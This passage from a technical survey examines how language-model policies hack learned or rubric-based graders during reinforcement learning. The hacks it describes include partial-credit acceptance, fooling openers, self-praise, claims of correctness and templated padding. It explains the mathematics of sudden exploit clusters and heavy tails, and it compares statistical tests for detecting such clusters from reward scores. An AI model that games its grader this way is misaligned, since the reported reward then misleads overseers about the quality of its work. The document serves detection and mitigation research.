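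The policy did not find one trick and repeat it. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the judge's errors into three types:

- accepting a response that met only part of a criterion (36% of cases)
- treating something implied as though the response had stated it (35%)
- accepting a related topic in place of the exact claim (29%).

These shares barely changed during training. The policy received a growing number of small, undeserved credits of the same kinds, as one would expect from gradual overoptimization.

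With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of new credits that were rejected stayed between 15% and 21% and showed no upward trend. But a stronger judge can't correct for a poor rubric. In the same run, models grading with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models grading without it preferred the original. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for medical consultations, where training raised the answers' coverage score by five points and lowered their appropriateness score by 28. A gold score that uses the same rubric as the training judge can miss this kind of damage altogether.

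There is less evidence on whether the formulas from Gao and colleagues fit judges. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that larger policies and larger judges were both associated with higher peak gold scores. It does not present its curves against KL divergence as evidence, because part of the processing history of the KL values is missing.

### Why a tiny cluster can take over

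A short calculation shows how the same optimization can produce a slow drift in one case and a jump in the other. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy.

Here β is the coefficient of the penalty and has nothing to do with the fitted β above. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting policy gives response y, and r(y) for its reward. The policy that maximizes the objective is

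π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy π, the objective becomes

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

The formula multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β), which grows exponentially with the reward r. If the starting policy's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the resulting scores are also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation and a mean of 1/β. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 therefore shifts the whole distribution to the right, moving its mean from 1 to 2.

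If we add a cluster of responses that score 10 and have a total starting probability of one in a million, the cluster's weight is 0.000001 × exp(10/β), and the weight of the ordinary responses is exp(1/(2β²)). The table compares the best policies with and without the cluster.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score without the cluster | 1 | 2 |
| KL divergence without the cluster | 0.5 | 2 |
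| Cluster's share of responses | 1.3% | 98.5% |
| Mean score with the cluster | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| KL divergence with the cluster | 0.6 | 13.6 |

The cluster hardly affects the average at β = 1, but it makes up almost the whole distribution at β = 0.5. Most of the change happens within a narrow range, with the cluster's share growing from 10% to 90% as β falls from about 0.81 to 0.57.

The gold score changes just as abruptly. Suppose an ordinary response's gold score is half its proxy score, and every response in the cluster has a gold score of zero. Halving β would raise the average gold score from 0.5 to 1 if there were no cluster, but with the cluster the average drops from about 0.49 to 0.015.

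The jump happens because the two ways of raising the average score require different amounts of KL divergence. Shifting the bell curve by an amount g requires g²/2, so each further point takes more than the last. Moving responses into the cluster takes a lot at the start because the cluster is so rare, but the divergence then grows almost in proportion to the gain. Raising the average by 1 takes a KL divergence of 0.5 with a shift and about 1.1 with the cluster, while raising it by 5 takes 12.5 with a shift and only about 6.2 with the cluster. Optimization therefore favors general drift when the penalty is strong and the cluster when it is weak.

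Best-of-n shows a similar threshold. The chance of drawing a one-in-a-million response is about 0.1% with n = 1,000, 5.8% with n = 60,000, and 63% with n = 1,000,000. A gold score measured up to n = 1,000 could fit a smooth curve perfectly without revealing the cluster.

#### An optimum is not a training run

The table compares the best policies for two penalties. It doesn't show how a policy changes during a run, where β is usually fixed and the policy may never reach the optimum.

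The formula accounts for every possible response, whereas training reinforces only the responses that the policy samples. A run of 300 steps with 256 responses per step draws 76,800 responses. Unless training made the cluster more common, the run would have only about a 7% chance of sampling even one response from it. The run would look gradual even though the best policy for its reward consists almost entirely of the exploit. Because training depends on what the policy samples, exposure, which counts the rewards an exploit actually earns, predicted the exploits in the previous section, and the surges there needed no change in the penalty.

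Rarity also affects the optimum much less than it affects training. Making the cluster a thousand times rarer only lowers the β at which it makes up half of all responses from about 0.67 to 0.43, but in a training run, it would divide the expected number of early rewards by a thousand.

### When errors have a heavy tail

In the cases above, the cluster must fill most of the policy's output to raise the average reward very far. If the grader's errors can be large enough, a cluster that fills only a small fraction of the output can do the same, while the KL divergence stays close to zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves when this is possible.

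"Catastrophic Goodhart" defines the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the grader's error. Its first theorem applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target M and any ε above zero, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

The proof builds one. It picks a very high threshold t and raises the probability of a score above t to c/t, for some constant c. Those scores are all greater than t, so they add at least about c to the mean. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

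(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(score above t)].

In a heavy-tailed distribution, P shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so the magnitude of its logarithm grows more slowly than t. After division by t, the penalty therefore approaches zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x³ for x above 1. Raising the probability of a score above 10,000 to one in 1,000 then increases the mean by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 from the original distribution. If the probability of a score above x were e^(−x) instead, the same change would increase the mean by about 10, with a KL divergence of about 10. A higher threshold wouldn't help, because the KL divergence would grow about as fast as the gain in the mean.

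Another theorem extends the result to language models. If the scores of the starting policy's responses are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues also show that if true quality is light-tailed (not heavy-tailed), its average can't move far when the KL divergence is small. Together, these results mean that reward can grow without limit while average quality is no better than at the start, which Kwa and colleagues call *catastrophic Goodhart*.

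The result does not require a cluster. In the example with 1/x³, 999 responses in every 1,000 are as good as before, so the training is wasted but the policy doesn't collapse. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and they think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing.

#### When light-tailed errors are harmless

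Another theorem shows that optimization works if the error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. The quality of the best policy then grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks to zero.

In the formula for the best policy, the factor exp((V + X)/β) equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so optimization raises quality exactly as much as it would with a perfect grader. It also raises the error, but that does no harm.

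Kwa and colleagues found the same contrast when they modeled optimization as keeping only responses whose reward exceeds a cutoff. When errors are independent of quality and sufficiently light-tailed, raising the cutoff raises average quality without limit. If the errors are still independent but their tail is much heavier than that of quality, average quality eventually returns to its original value, because the few responses above a very high cutoff got there through huge errors and are otherwise ordinary.

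Independence between error and quality is a strong assumption, and the weaker assumption that errors average zero at every level of quality isn't enough. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The grader scores very good and very bad responses exactly right, but it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of responses with a quality between −1 and 1. No matter how high the cutoff is, nearly all the responses that score above it are middling ones with large positive errors.

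This helps explain the gradual pattern. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly looked light-tailed, so the gold score should not fall if errors are independent of quality. But Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality are not independent, and that the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. For example, padding an answer to please a grader raises the error and lowers the quality.

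### Why a yes-or-no judge is still exploitable

Catastrophic Goodhart requires rewards with no upper limit, so it can't happen with a judge that gives 0 or 1. With such a judge, raising the average reward by g requires a KL divergence of at least 2g² (Pinsker's inequality), whatever errors the judge makes. For example, a gain of 0.5 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5 nats.

The penalty gives little protection when its coefficient is as small as 0.01, the value used in the run that collapsed into "Thought Process:". The limit on rewards prevents a few responses from raising the average reward enormously, but it doesn't prevent a worthless response from filling the model's output.

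On a given prompt, the formula for the best policy multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, exp(1/β). Suppose the starting policy solves a problem in 20% of attempts and writes an opener that fools the judge in 0.01%. In the best policy, correct solutions are still 2,000 times as common as the opener. But on a problem that the starting policy never solves, the opener is the only response that the judge accepts. With β = 0.01, it would make up nearly all of the best policy's responses.

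An ideal policy would therefore solve the problems it can and cheat on the rest, but the collapsed policies cheated on nearly everything. One likely reason is that a network doesn't learn its response to each prompt separately. If the judge accepts an opener on 90% of problems and honest attempts on 60%, updates that favor the opener on hard problems will also make it more common on easy ones.

Rubric scores also have a maximum, and a policy's responses can reach it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a rubric judge that could give high scores to responses that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. After 600 steps in one run, all eight responses to a prompt received full marks in 41.2% of groups. In those groups, the rubric score no longer distinguished good responses from bad ones, so it could neither reinforce the good ones nor discourage the exploit.

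### The two patterns side by side

The table compares typical cases. The sudden column assumes that the policy samples the exploit often enough to learn it.

| | Gradual overoptimization | Sudden cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Which responses change | Most of them, a little at a time | A few at first, then nearly all |
| Grader's average score | Rises smoothly | Shows little sign of the exploit, then surges |
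| Distribution of scores | Moves to the right with much the same shape | A second peak grows as the first shrinks; with a yes-or-no judge, only the acceptance rate rises |
| Gold score | Rises, levels off and slowly falls | Can rise normally until the exploit spreads, then drops steeply |
| KL divergence | Grows smoothly | Jumps as the exploit spreads |
| Useful remedy | Stop near the gold peak; use a stronger grader or more preference data | Find the shared feature and repair the grader |

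Sudden clusters and gradual overoptimization share some remedies. A stronger grader may have fewer exploits as well as smaller errors, and stopping early helps with a cluster if someone notices the surge in time. But using the gold score to decide when to stop works less well for a cluster, because the gold score may give no warning, as in Huang and colleagues' mathematics run.

Rubric defects can also be repaired before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes this approach, on the grounds that most other methods leave the defects in place and try to limit the damage during training.

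### Mixed cases

#### Errors among the highest scores

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute overoptimization in general to errors at the top of the grader's scale. They describe each response by its percentile in true quality, u, and assume that the grader's scores have the same distribution as u but may rank responses in the wrong order. They prove that the grader's errors then affect the best policy's true quality but not its KL divergence. Errors at high scores matter most because a response with score s is weighted in proportion to exp(s/β).

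With β = 0.1, a response at the top of the scale counts about 150 times as much as one in the middle, so errors among low-scoring responses hardly matter. If the grader ranks the best 10% correctly and misjudges the rest, the policy still approaches the best possible result at a moderate KL divergence. But if the grader reverses the order of the best responses, the policy looks acceptable at a small KL divergence and then gets worse as the divergence grows.

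The researchers also tested the idea by having GPT-4.1 compare pairs of very good responses and add criteria to the rubrics that distinguished them. On health questions, the trained policy's win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7% with the original rubrics to 34.4% with rubrics refined on several diverse pairs. In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and declined rapidly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics maintained their performance until late in training.

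The theory shows where a grader needs to be accurate, and it applies to both patterns because a worthless cluster with high scores is an error at the top of the scale. But it can't predict whether a grader will fail gradually or suddenly, because its assumptions leave out what makes a cluster sudden. It assumes that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so no group can score far above the rest. It also assumes that a grader's score depends only on true quality, so two equally worthless responses must get the same score, whereas an exploit matters because it scores far higher than other worthless responses.

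#### Injected biases

An experiment with known biases shows how much the speed of reward hacking can vary. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a rubric judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a warm closing tone, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. The researchers tested each one on a set of instruction-following tasks and a set of health questions, using the rubric score without the bonus as the gold score.

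The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The researchers dated the onset of hacking to when the reward had pulled away from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. They estimated the onset using 12 combinations of thresholds and chose the most common estimate. The range of estimates shows how sharp the change was.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds |
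|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 68 | 11 steps |
| Health | Words | 91 | 4 steps |
| Instructions | Words | 116 | 46 steps |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 142 steps |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 6 steps |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 14 steps |

Features that appeared late could still spread quickly. Self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear on either task, but then crossed all the thresholds within 14 steps. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses.

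Wang and colleagues suggest that the format was hard for the policy to produce. When they asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and each of the others in at least 95%. So an exploit with a clear shared feature can still spread gradually if the policy has to learn how to produce it.

Features spread earlier when, in the first 60 steps, they were about as common in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones. Self-praise, which was less common in successful responses, spread last. The researchers attribute this to training for good answers, which can either help a feature spread or slow it down. Six runs are too few to establish this, and how often the policy used each feature may matter too. The researchers also suspect that the features in the two runs without hacking were too rare for the policy to discover.

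The bonus size affected the onset more than the later growth. For the rewarded words on health questions, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 and shortened the growth from 20% to 60% of responses from 29 steps to 20. For the format, the growth time didn't change. GRPO's group normalization may be part of the reason, because it cancels much of a larger bonus.

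These exploits also did less damage than the openers and symbols that replaced whole answers. A policy can add a friendly closing to a good medical answer. On a health benchmark, the original model scored 42.8, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. The score still rose slightly with a bonus for tone (43.2) or for certain words (44.4). Only the bonus for self-praise lowered the score below the original, to 36.1. A feature can therefore take over suddenly while the gold score merely stops improving.

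#### A template behind a smooth decline

A policy can also settle on a template while its average gold score falls slowly, as in gradual overoptimization. This happened in the rubric runs by Yang and colleagues, where the gold score fell over hundreds of steps. The late responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content. On science questions, every late response ran to the length limit.

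To counter the template, the researchers removed a random part of the rubric from the reward at each step, using the same reduced rubric for all responses to a prompt. A template that satisfies one general criterion then earns nothing for it whenever that criterion is missing. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the average gold score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. The peak scores changed much less, and on science questions the gold score still fell by 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

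## Tests that use only the scores

Training software already records a reward for every response, so running statistical tests on those rewards takes almost no extra work. The tests don't require a gold score or reading any responses.

To compare the tests, suppose a policy generates 1,024 responses to one prompt. Ordinary responses make up 98% of them, and their scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 2%, about 20 responses, share an exploit, and their scores are normally distributed with mean 6 and standard deviation 0.5.

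The exploit raises the average score by only 0.02 × 6 = 0.12, which would look like ordinary progress. But about 20 scores exceed 4, whereas 1,024 ordinary responses would produce 0.03 such scores on average.

| Test | What it looks for | Does it find the cluster? | Closest use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count above a reference quantile | Too many very high scores | Yes | Training on games and robot control |
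| Kolmogorov–Smirnov and other two-sample tests | Any change from the starting policy | Mostly no | A related measure in training image generators |
| Hartigan's dip test | More than one peak | No | Total returns of whole training runs |
| Gaussian mixtures compared by BIC | A second bell curve | Yes | Selecting among sampled answers |
| Hill estimator | A heavy tail | No, it wrongly suggests a heavy tail | Two reward models, outside training |
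| Generalized Pareto fit | The shape of the tail | No | Toxicity scores |

None of these uses involved testing a learned grader's scores while training a language model by reinforcement learning, so all six are proposals by analogy for that purpose. Miao and colleagues ran a formal outlier test during such training, but they applied it to the reward model's internal representations.

Real scores are also less tidy than those in the example. *RewardBench* (2024) recorded the scores of dozens of reward models and found that they usually did not follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

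### Counting extreme scores

The simplest test takes a threshold from the starting policy's scores, such as the value that 99.9% of them fall below, and counts how many new scores exceed it. If nothing has changed and the scores are independent, the count K among n new scores follows a binomial distribution:

P(K ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n,

where p is 0.001 and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j scores out of n. In the example, we would expect one score above the threshold and find about 21. The probability of that happening by chance is about 10^−20.

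Estimating a 99.9% quantile accurately takes many thousands of reference scores. With only 1,024, a developer can instead count the new scores that exceed the highest reference score. If 1,024 reference scores and 1,024 new scores come from the same distribution, whatever its shape, the probability that the k highest are all new is at most 1/2^k. For k = 20, that is less than one in a million.

A high count can occur without a cluster. If the policy improved and every ordinary score rose by one point, about 19 of 1,024 scores would exceed the old 99.9% quantile, nearly as many as in the example. Subtracting each sample's median before counting corrects for this, because the improvement moves the median by one point, while the exploit moves it by only 0.03. A heavy tail can still produce a high count after the subtraction.

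Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, used similar rules on episodes from Atari games, simulated robots and other environments. One rule flags any score above

Q₃ + 3 × (Q₃ − Q₁),

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles. In the example, this limit is about 4.9. The rule flags about 20 exploits and almost no ordinary responses.

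Their other rule flags scores more than three median absolute deviations from the median. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the scores from their median. For a normal distribution it is only about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so the limits in the example are about −2.0 and 2.1. The rule would flag the exploits and about 38 ordinary responses, about 18 of them for high scores.

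Shihab and colleagues report that their set of six detectors found 81.7% of the real cases of reward hacking, and that 78.4% of the episodes it flagged were real cases. These figures don't measure how well the two rules work alone, because they cover all six detectors, some of which compared the reward with the true objective.

### Comparing all the scores with the starting policy's

Two-sample tests compare the complete set of new scores with scores from the starting policy. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test calculates

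D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. It assumes independent scores but no particular shape. For two samples of 1,024, D must exceed about 1.36 × √(2/1,024) = 0.060 to be significant at the 5% level. The exploit changes F by at most 0.02, because it involves only 2% of the responses, so the test will usually miss it.

If every score rose by 0.2 instead, D would be about 0.08, which would be significant. The test is therefore more sensitive to a slight general improvement than to the exploit.

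The Mann–Whitney test has the same weakness. It estimates the probability that a random new score is higher than a random old one. The exploit raises this probability from 0.50 to 0.51, with a standard error of 0.013. The t-test compares averages, so the exploit's high scores count for more. The difference of 0.12 is about 2.3 standard errors, which would be significant a little more than half the time. But a general rise of 0.12 would be significant even more often.

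These tests ask whether the distribution has changed, which is the wrong question once training is under way. A successful run changes it too.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) shows how hard such comparisons are to interpret. The researchers trained an image generator on four reward models at once. Human experts judged that the generator began to exploit one of them, HPS, at step 200. The researchers then looked for signs of this exploitation in the scores of 50 images per prompt.

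The average HPS score fell only from 0.256 to 0.253 between steps 100 and 200, and the standard deviation showed no clear sign of a problem either. The KL divergence between the HPS scores and a reference distribution jumped from 9.2 to 20.0, but it also more than doubled for the other three reward models, so the jump didn't show which one was being exploited. By step 300, the HPS divergence had fallen to 5.3, below its level before the exploit appeared, so a developer who checked only then would have seen nothing unusual.

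### Hartigan's dip test

An outlier mode forms a second peak, so a test for more than one peak seems a natural choice. The best known is the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan published in 1985. It calculates

dip = min over G of max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|,

where F is the distribution function of the sample and G can be any distribution with a single peak. A large dip means that no single-peaked distribution fits the scores well.

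The p-value comes from comparing the dip with the dips of random samples from a uniform distribution. Hartigan and Hartigan conjectured that, for large samples, the uniform is the hardest single-peaked distribution to distinguish from one with several peaks. According to MIT's *Comments on the Unadjusted Dip Test Quantile Table* (2012), the standard table of critical values is based on 1,000,001 simulated samples at each sample size, compared with 9,999 for the original table. The software described in R Documentation's *dip.test* interpolates √n times the dip for sample sizes between those in the table. With 1,024 scores, the dip must exceed roughly 0.015 to be significant at the 5% level.

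The exploit in the example can't produce a dip that large. Adding it to the ordinary scores lowers their distribution function by up to 0.02 in the gap between the two groups. A curve halfway between the functions with and without the exploit is never more than 0.01 from the true one, and it can still have a single peak, with the last 1% of its probability spread thinly far to the right. The dip of the underlying distribution is therefore at most 0.01, half the exploit's share of responses. A direct calculation for this example gives about 0.005.

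Random variation raises the dip of a real sample, but rarely enough to reach 0.015. With 1,024 scores, the test is likely to find an exploit of this shape only if it makes up at least about 6% of responses.

That delay matters because exploits can spread suddenly. In the earlier growth model, an exploit that starts at 1% of responses and takes over at step 100 reaches 2% at step 50 and 6% at about step 83. Counting extreme scores could find it 50 steps before it takes over, while the dip test would find it only about 17 steps before.

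With more scores, the dip test could detect smaller clusters. Mächler notes in *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations* that √n times the dip has a limiting distribution, so the critical value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Detecting a 2% cluster of this shape would take about 10,000 scores for the same prompt.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) uses the dip test in reinforcement learning to check whether training runs fall into two groups, based on one return from each run. This can show that some runs succeed and others fail, but not that a policy has found an exploit.

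### Fitting two bell curves

Another approach is to fit the scores with one normal distribution, then with a mixture of two, and check whether the second fit is enough better to justify its extra complexity. The mixture has the density

f(s) = (1 − w) × N(s; μ₁, σ₁²) + w × N(s; μ₂, σ₂²),

where w is the share of responses in the second group and N is the normal density with the given mean and variance. The usual comparison is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz proposed in 1978:

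BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of scores, and L is the likelihood of the scores under the fitted model. A lower BIC is better. One normal distribution has two parameters and the mixture has five, so the mixture's penalty is larger by 3 ln 1,024, or about 21. In the example, the mixture lowers the other term, −2 ln L, by about 365. Its BIC is therefore lower by about 344, which is very strong evidence for the mixture over a single normal distribution.

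Unlike a count, the fit estimates where the cluster is and how many responses it contains. But it assumes the scores in each group are normally distributed. If the scores have one skewed peak, two overlapping bell curves may fit it better than one, and BIC will then favor the mixture even though there is no second group. A developer should therefore also check that the fitted groups are well separated.

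If a policy repeats one exact string in answer to the same prompt, a deterministic reward model gives every copy the same score. The fit can then shrink one bell curve onto that score, which makes the likelihood infinite. Software usually prevents this by setting a minimum variance. Many identical scores are also a warning sign, although rounding can produce them too.

#### Clusters without an exploit

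Even two clearly separated groups may be harmless. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) examined scores from three reward models and consistently found that the scores for a single prompt formed two groups, each roughly normally distributed. For one of the reward models, the researchers plotted the scores of 1,024 responses to each of nine grade-school mathematics problems. The responses came from a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that Bradley–Terry training causes the split by pushing the scores of preferred and rejected responses apart.

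*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) examines when best-of-n sampling starts to choose worse answers as n grows. Its method fits two bell curves to the scores for a problem, then treats the higher-scoring group as correct answers and the lower-scoring group as incorrect ones.

If the lower group is more spread out, its highest scores eventually overtake those of the higher group. Among n draws from a normal distribution, the highest is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Setting the two groups' highest scores equal gives the crossover point:

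n* = exp[(μ_high − μ_low)² / (2(σ_low − σ_high)²)].

The method stops sampling at about n*. Yano and colleagues tested it on 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 responses for each. It improved accuracy where best-of-n would otherwise have got worse, and needed fewer samples, when used with a reward model that was especially easy to exploit.

But the two fitted curves don't indicate which group is correct, and in 11% of cases the incorrect answers had the higher average score. In the running example, the method would label the exploits as correct because they form the higher-scoring group. The formula gives n* = e^72, or about 10^31, so the method would never stop early and best-of-n would keep choosing the exploit.

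To monitor a training run, one could fit a mixture to the starting policy's scores on a prompt and look for a new group in the current policy's scores on the same prompt. This would remove false alarms from groups that existed at the start, but it could still flag a policy that had learned to solve a problem it used to fail.

### Estimating the tail

The remaining two tests measure how quickly high scores become rare, not whether they form a cluster. They address the problem described in the heavy-tail theorems, where a few enormous scores can raise the average with almost no increase in KL divergence.

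#### The Hill estimator

Hill proposed this estimator in 1975. It assumes that, above some point, the probability of a score greater than x is proportional to x^(−1/ξ). A larger ξ means a heavier tail. If s₁ is the highest score, s₂ the second highest and so on, the estimate from the top k scores is

H = (1/k) × Σ ln(s_i / s_(k+1)), summed over i from 1 to k.

For a heavy-tailed distribution, the standard error of H is about ξ/√k, according to *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022). Choosing k is hard because a small k makes the estimate noisy, while a large one includes ordinary scores that aren't in the tail. Analysts usually plot H against k and look for a range where H stays level.

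In the running example, with exactly 20 exploits, the typical estimates are:

| Scores used (k) | Estimate of ξ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.50 |

Both groups are normally distributed and therefore light-tailed, but the gap between them makes the estimate high. The estimate changes so slowly from 20 to 100 scores that an analyst could wrongly conclude that the scores have a heavy tail with ξ of about 0.55.

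*Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) points out that the estimator always gives a positive number, even when the true ξ is zero. For 1,024 ordinary scores with no exploit, the top 50 would give an estimate of about 0.21. The estimate also depends on the zero point of the scale, which is arbitrary for a Bradley–Terry reward model. Adding 10 to every score in the example would lower the estimate at k = 20 from 0.61 to 0.19.

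Scores with an upper limit need to be transformed before the Hill estimator is applied. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) converts a reward-model score r between 0 and 1 into 1/(1 − r), so scores near 1 become very large. It then applies the estimator to the highest scores for each prompt and uses the result to adapt how it selects a response, without training the policy.

#### The generalized Pareto fit

A more flexible method models how far scores exceed a high threshold u. For many distributions, the excess approximately follows

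P(score − u > y, given score > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential one, and a negative value means that scores have an upper limit. Adding a constant to every score doesn't matter as long as the threshold moves with it.

The fit needs a lot of data. For m scores above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√m. If the threshold is the 95% quantile, only 51 of the 1,024 scores exceed it, so the standard error is about 0.14 when ξ is near zero. About 20 of those 51 scores are exploits and the other 31 are ordinary. One smooth curve cannot describe both groups well.

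*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such fits mislead. Zhou measured the toxicity of text from four language models and tested whether the tails of the toxicity scores differed in shape between models. Three apparent findings turned out to be false.

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and a standard goodness-of-fit test did not reveal a problem. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 requires at least 1,570 scores above the threshold from each model, or about 31,400 responses per model if the threshold is the 95th percentile.

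The second error came from the scale of the toxicity scores, which were probabilities. Many of the highest were squeezed together just below 1. The first fits gave values of ξ around 0.9 to 1.2, which suggested heavy tails. After Zhou converted each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)), the estimates of ξ at a 99% threshold were between −0.18 and zero.

The third came from the choice of threshold. One of five thresholds gave a significant difference between two of the models, but the neighboring thresholds did not. Zhou recommends reporting the estimate across a range of thresholds.

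### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens, each starting with five random tokens, and scored them with Starling.

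They used the Hill estimator and probability plots. A probability plot compares the sorted scores with the values expected from a chosen distribution, such as the normal or the exponential. The points lie close to a straight line if the distribution fits.

| Reward model and text | Result |
|---|---|
| Pythia-based, random tokens | Approximately normal |
| Starling, Llama's responses | Approximately normal, with no stable Hill estimate |
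| Starling, random tokens | Ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier |

In the ambiguous case, the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of the range and fluctuated elsewhere. A value that low is weak evidence of a heavy tail, since normally distributed scores can also produce it. Kwa and colleagues considered Llama's responses the more realistic test and concluded that Starling was probably light-tailed.

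Random sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also searched for high-scoring text, using gradients to suggest which tokens to replace over 1,000 iterations. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's responses, but it was extremely improbable, with a log-probability of −1,339.7 under Llama.

Suppose a policy wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama. Its KL divergence from Llama would be about 0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35, and its average reward would rise by 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.019. The paper gives this gain as 0.0257, which doesn't match the factors it lists, but the error doesn't affect the conclusion. With the same KL divergence, a policy could write only responses from the top 1 in 600,000 of Llama's own output by reward, which would raise the average far more.

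This result is reassuring about catastrophic Goodhart for these two reward models, but it isn't evidence that they have no outlier modes, since the 20 exploits in the running example don't form a heavy tail either. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that their search could have missed higher-scoring sequences. Zhang and colleagues used a different search on another reward model and found gibberish that it scores highly.

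### What a clean sample can rule out

A policy may still write rare exploits even if a large sample contains none. If the policy writes an exploit with probability r, the chance of seeing none in N independent responses is (1 − r)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for r of about 3/N. Finding none in 16,000 responses still allows a rate of about 1 in 5,300.

A training run of 300 steps with 256 responses per step samples 76,800 responses. At that rate, the policy would write the exploit about 14 times, even if training never made it more common.

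In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, which used this batch size, exploits spread in the main runs only if they earned at least 1.92 rewards per step at the start. For an exploit that the judge always accepts, this corresponds to 0.75% of responses. A sample of 400 would probably include at least one such response, though someone would still have to recognize it. A sample of 1,024 may be enough to find exploits that are about to spread in a run like those, but it is far too small to rule out a rare exploit that becomes important over millions of responses.

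### Pooling, repetition and clipping

#### Pooling prompts

In the running example, all the responses answer the same prompt. A training batch usually contains many prompts with only a few responses to each, and the average score can differ widely between prompts.

In the image-generation study, for example, one reward model's average score was 0.14 for one prompt and 0.30 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.03 or 0.04 for each. A histogram of the scores for both prompts would have two separate peaks even if no image exploited the reward model.

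More ordinary differences between prompts also cause problems. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that up to 64% of the variation in a reward model's scores on HelpSteer2 lay between prompts. If the share were 64% in the example and each response answered a different prompt, the expected number of ordinary scores above 4 would rise from 0.03 to about 8.

A remedy is to subtract the median score of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. Using eight of these responses per prompt would reduce the expected number of ordinary scores above 4 to about 0.1, if scores vary by a similar amount on every prompt.

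Testing GRPO's group-normalized advantages instead of the raw scores would hide the exploit, because no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.47, however high the raw score is. A developer who wants to run these tests should record scores before the software normalizes them.

#### Testing at every step

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one of every 20 checks when nothing is wrong, so testing at each of 300 steps gives about 15 false alarms. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a level of about 0.017% for each.

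Counting extreme scores still works with this correction. Seven of 1,024 scores above the starting policy's 99.9% quantile would trigger an alarm, and the example has about 21. But the correction only accounts for chance, so if ordinary training gradually changes the shape of the distribution, the alarms will continue however strict the level is.

#### Clipping

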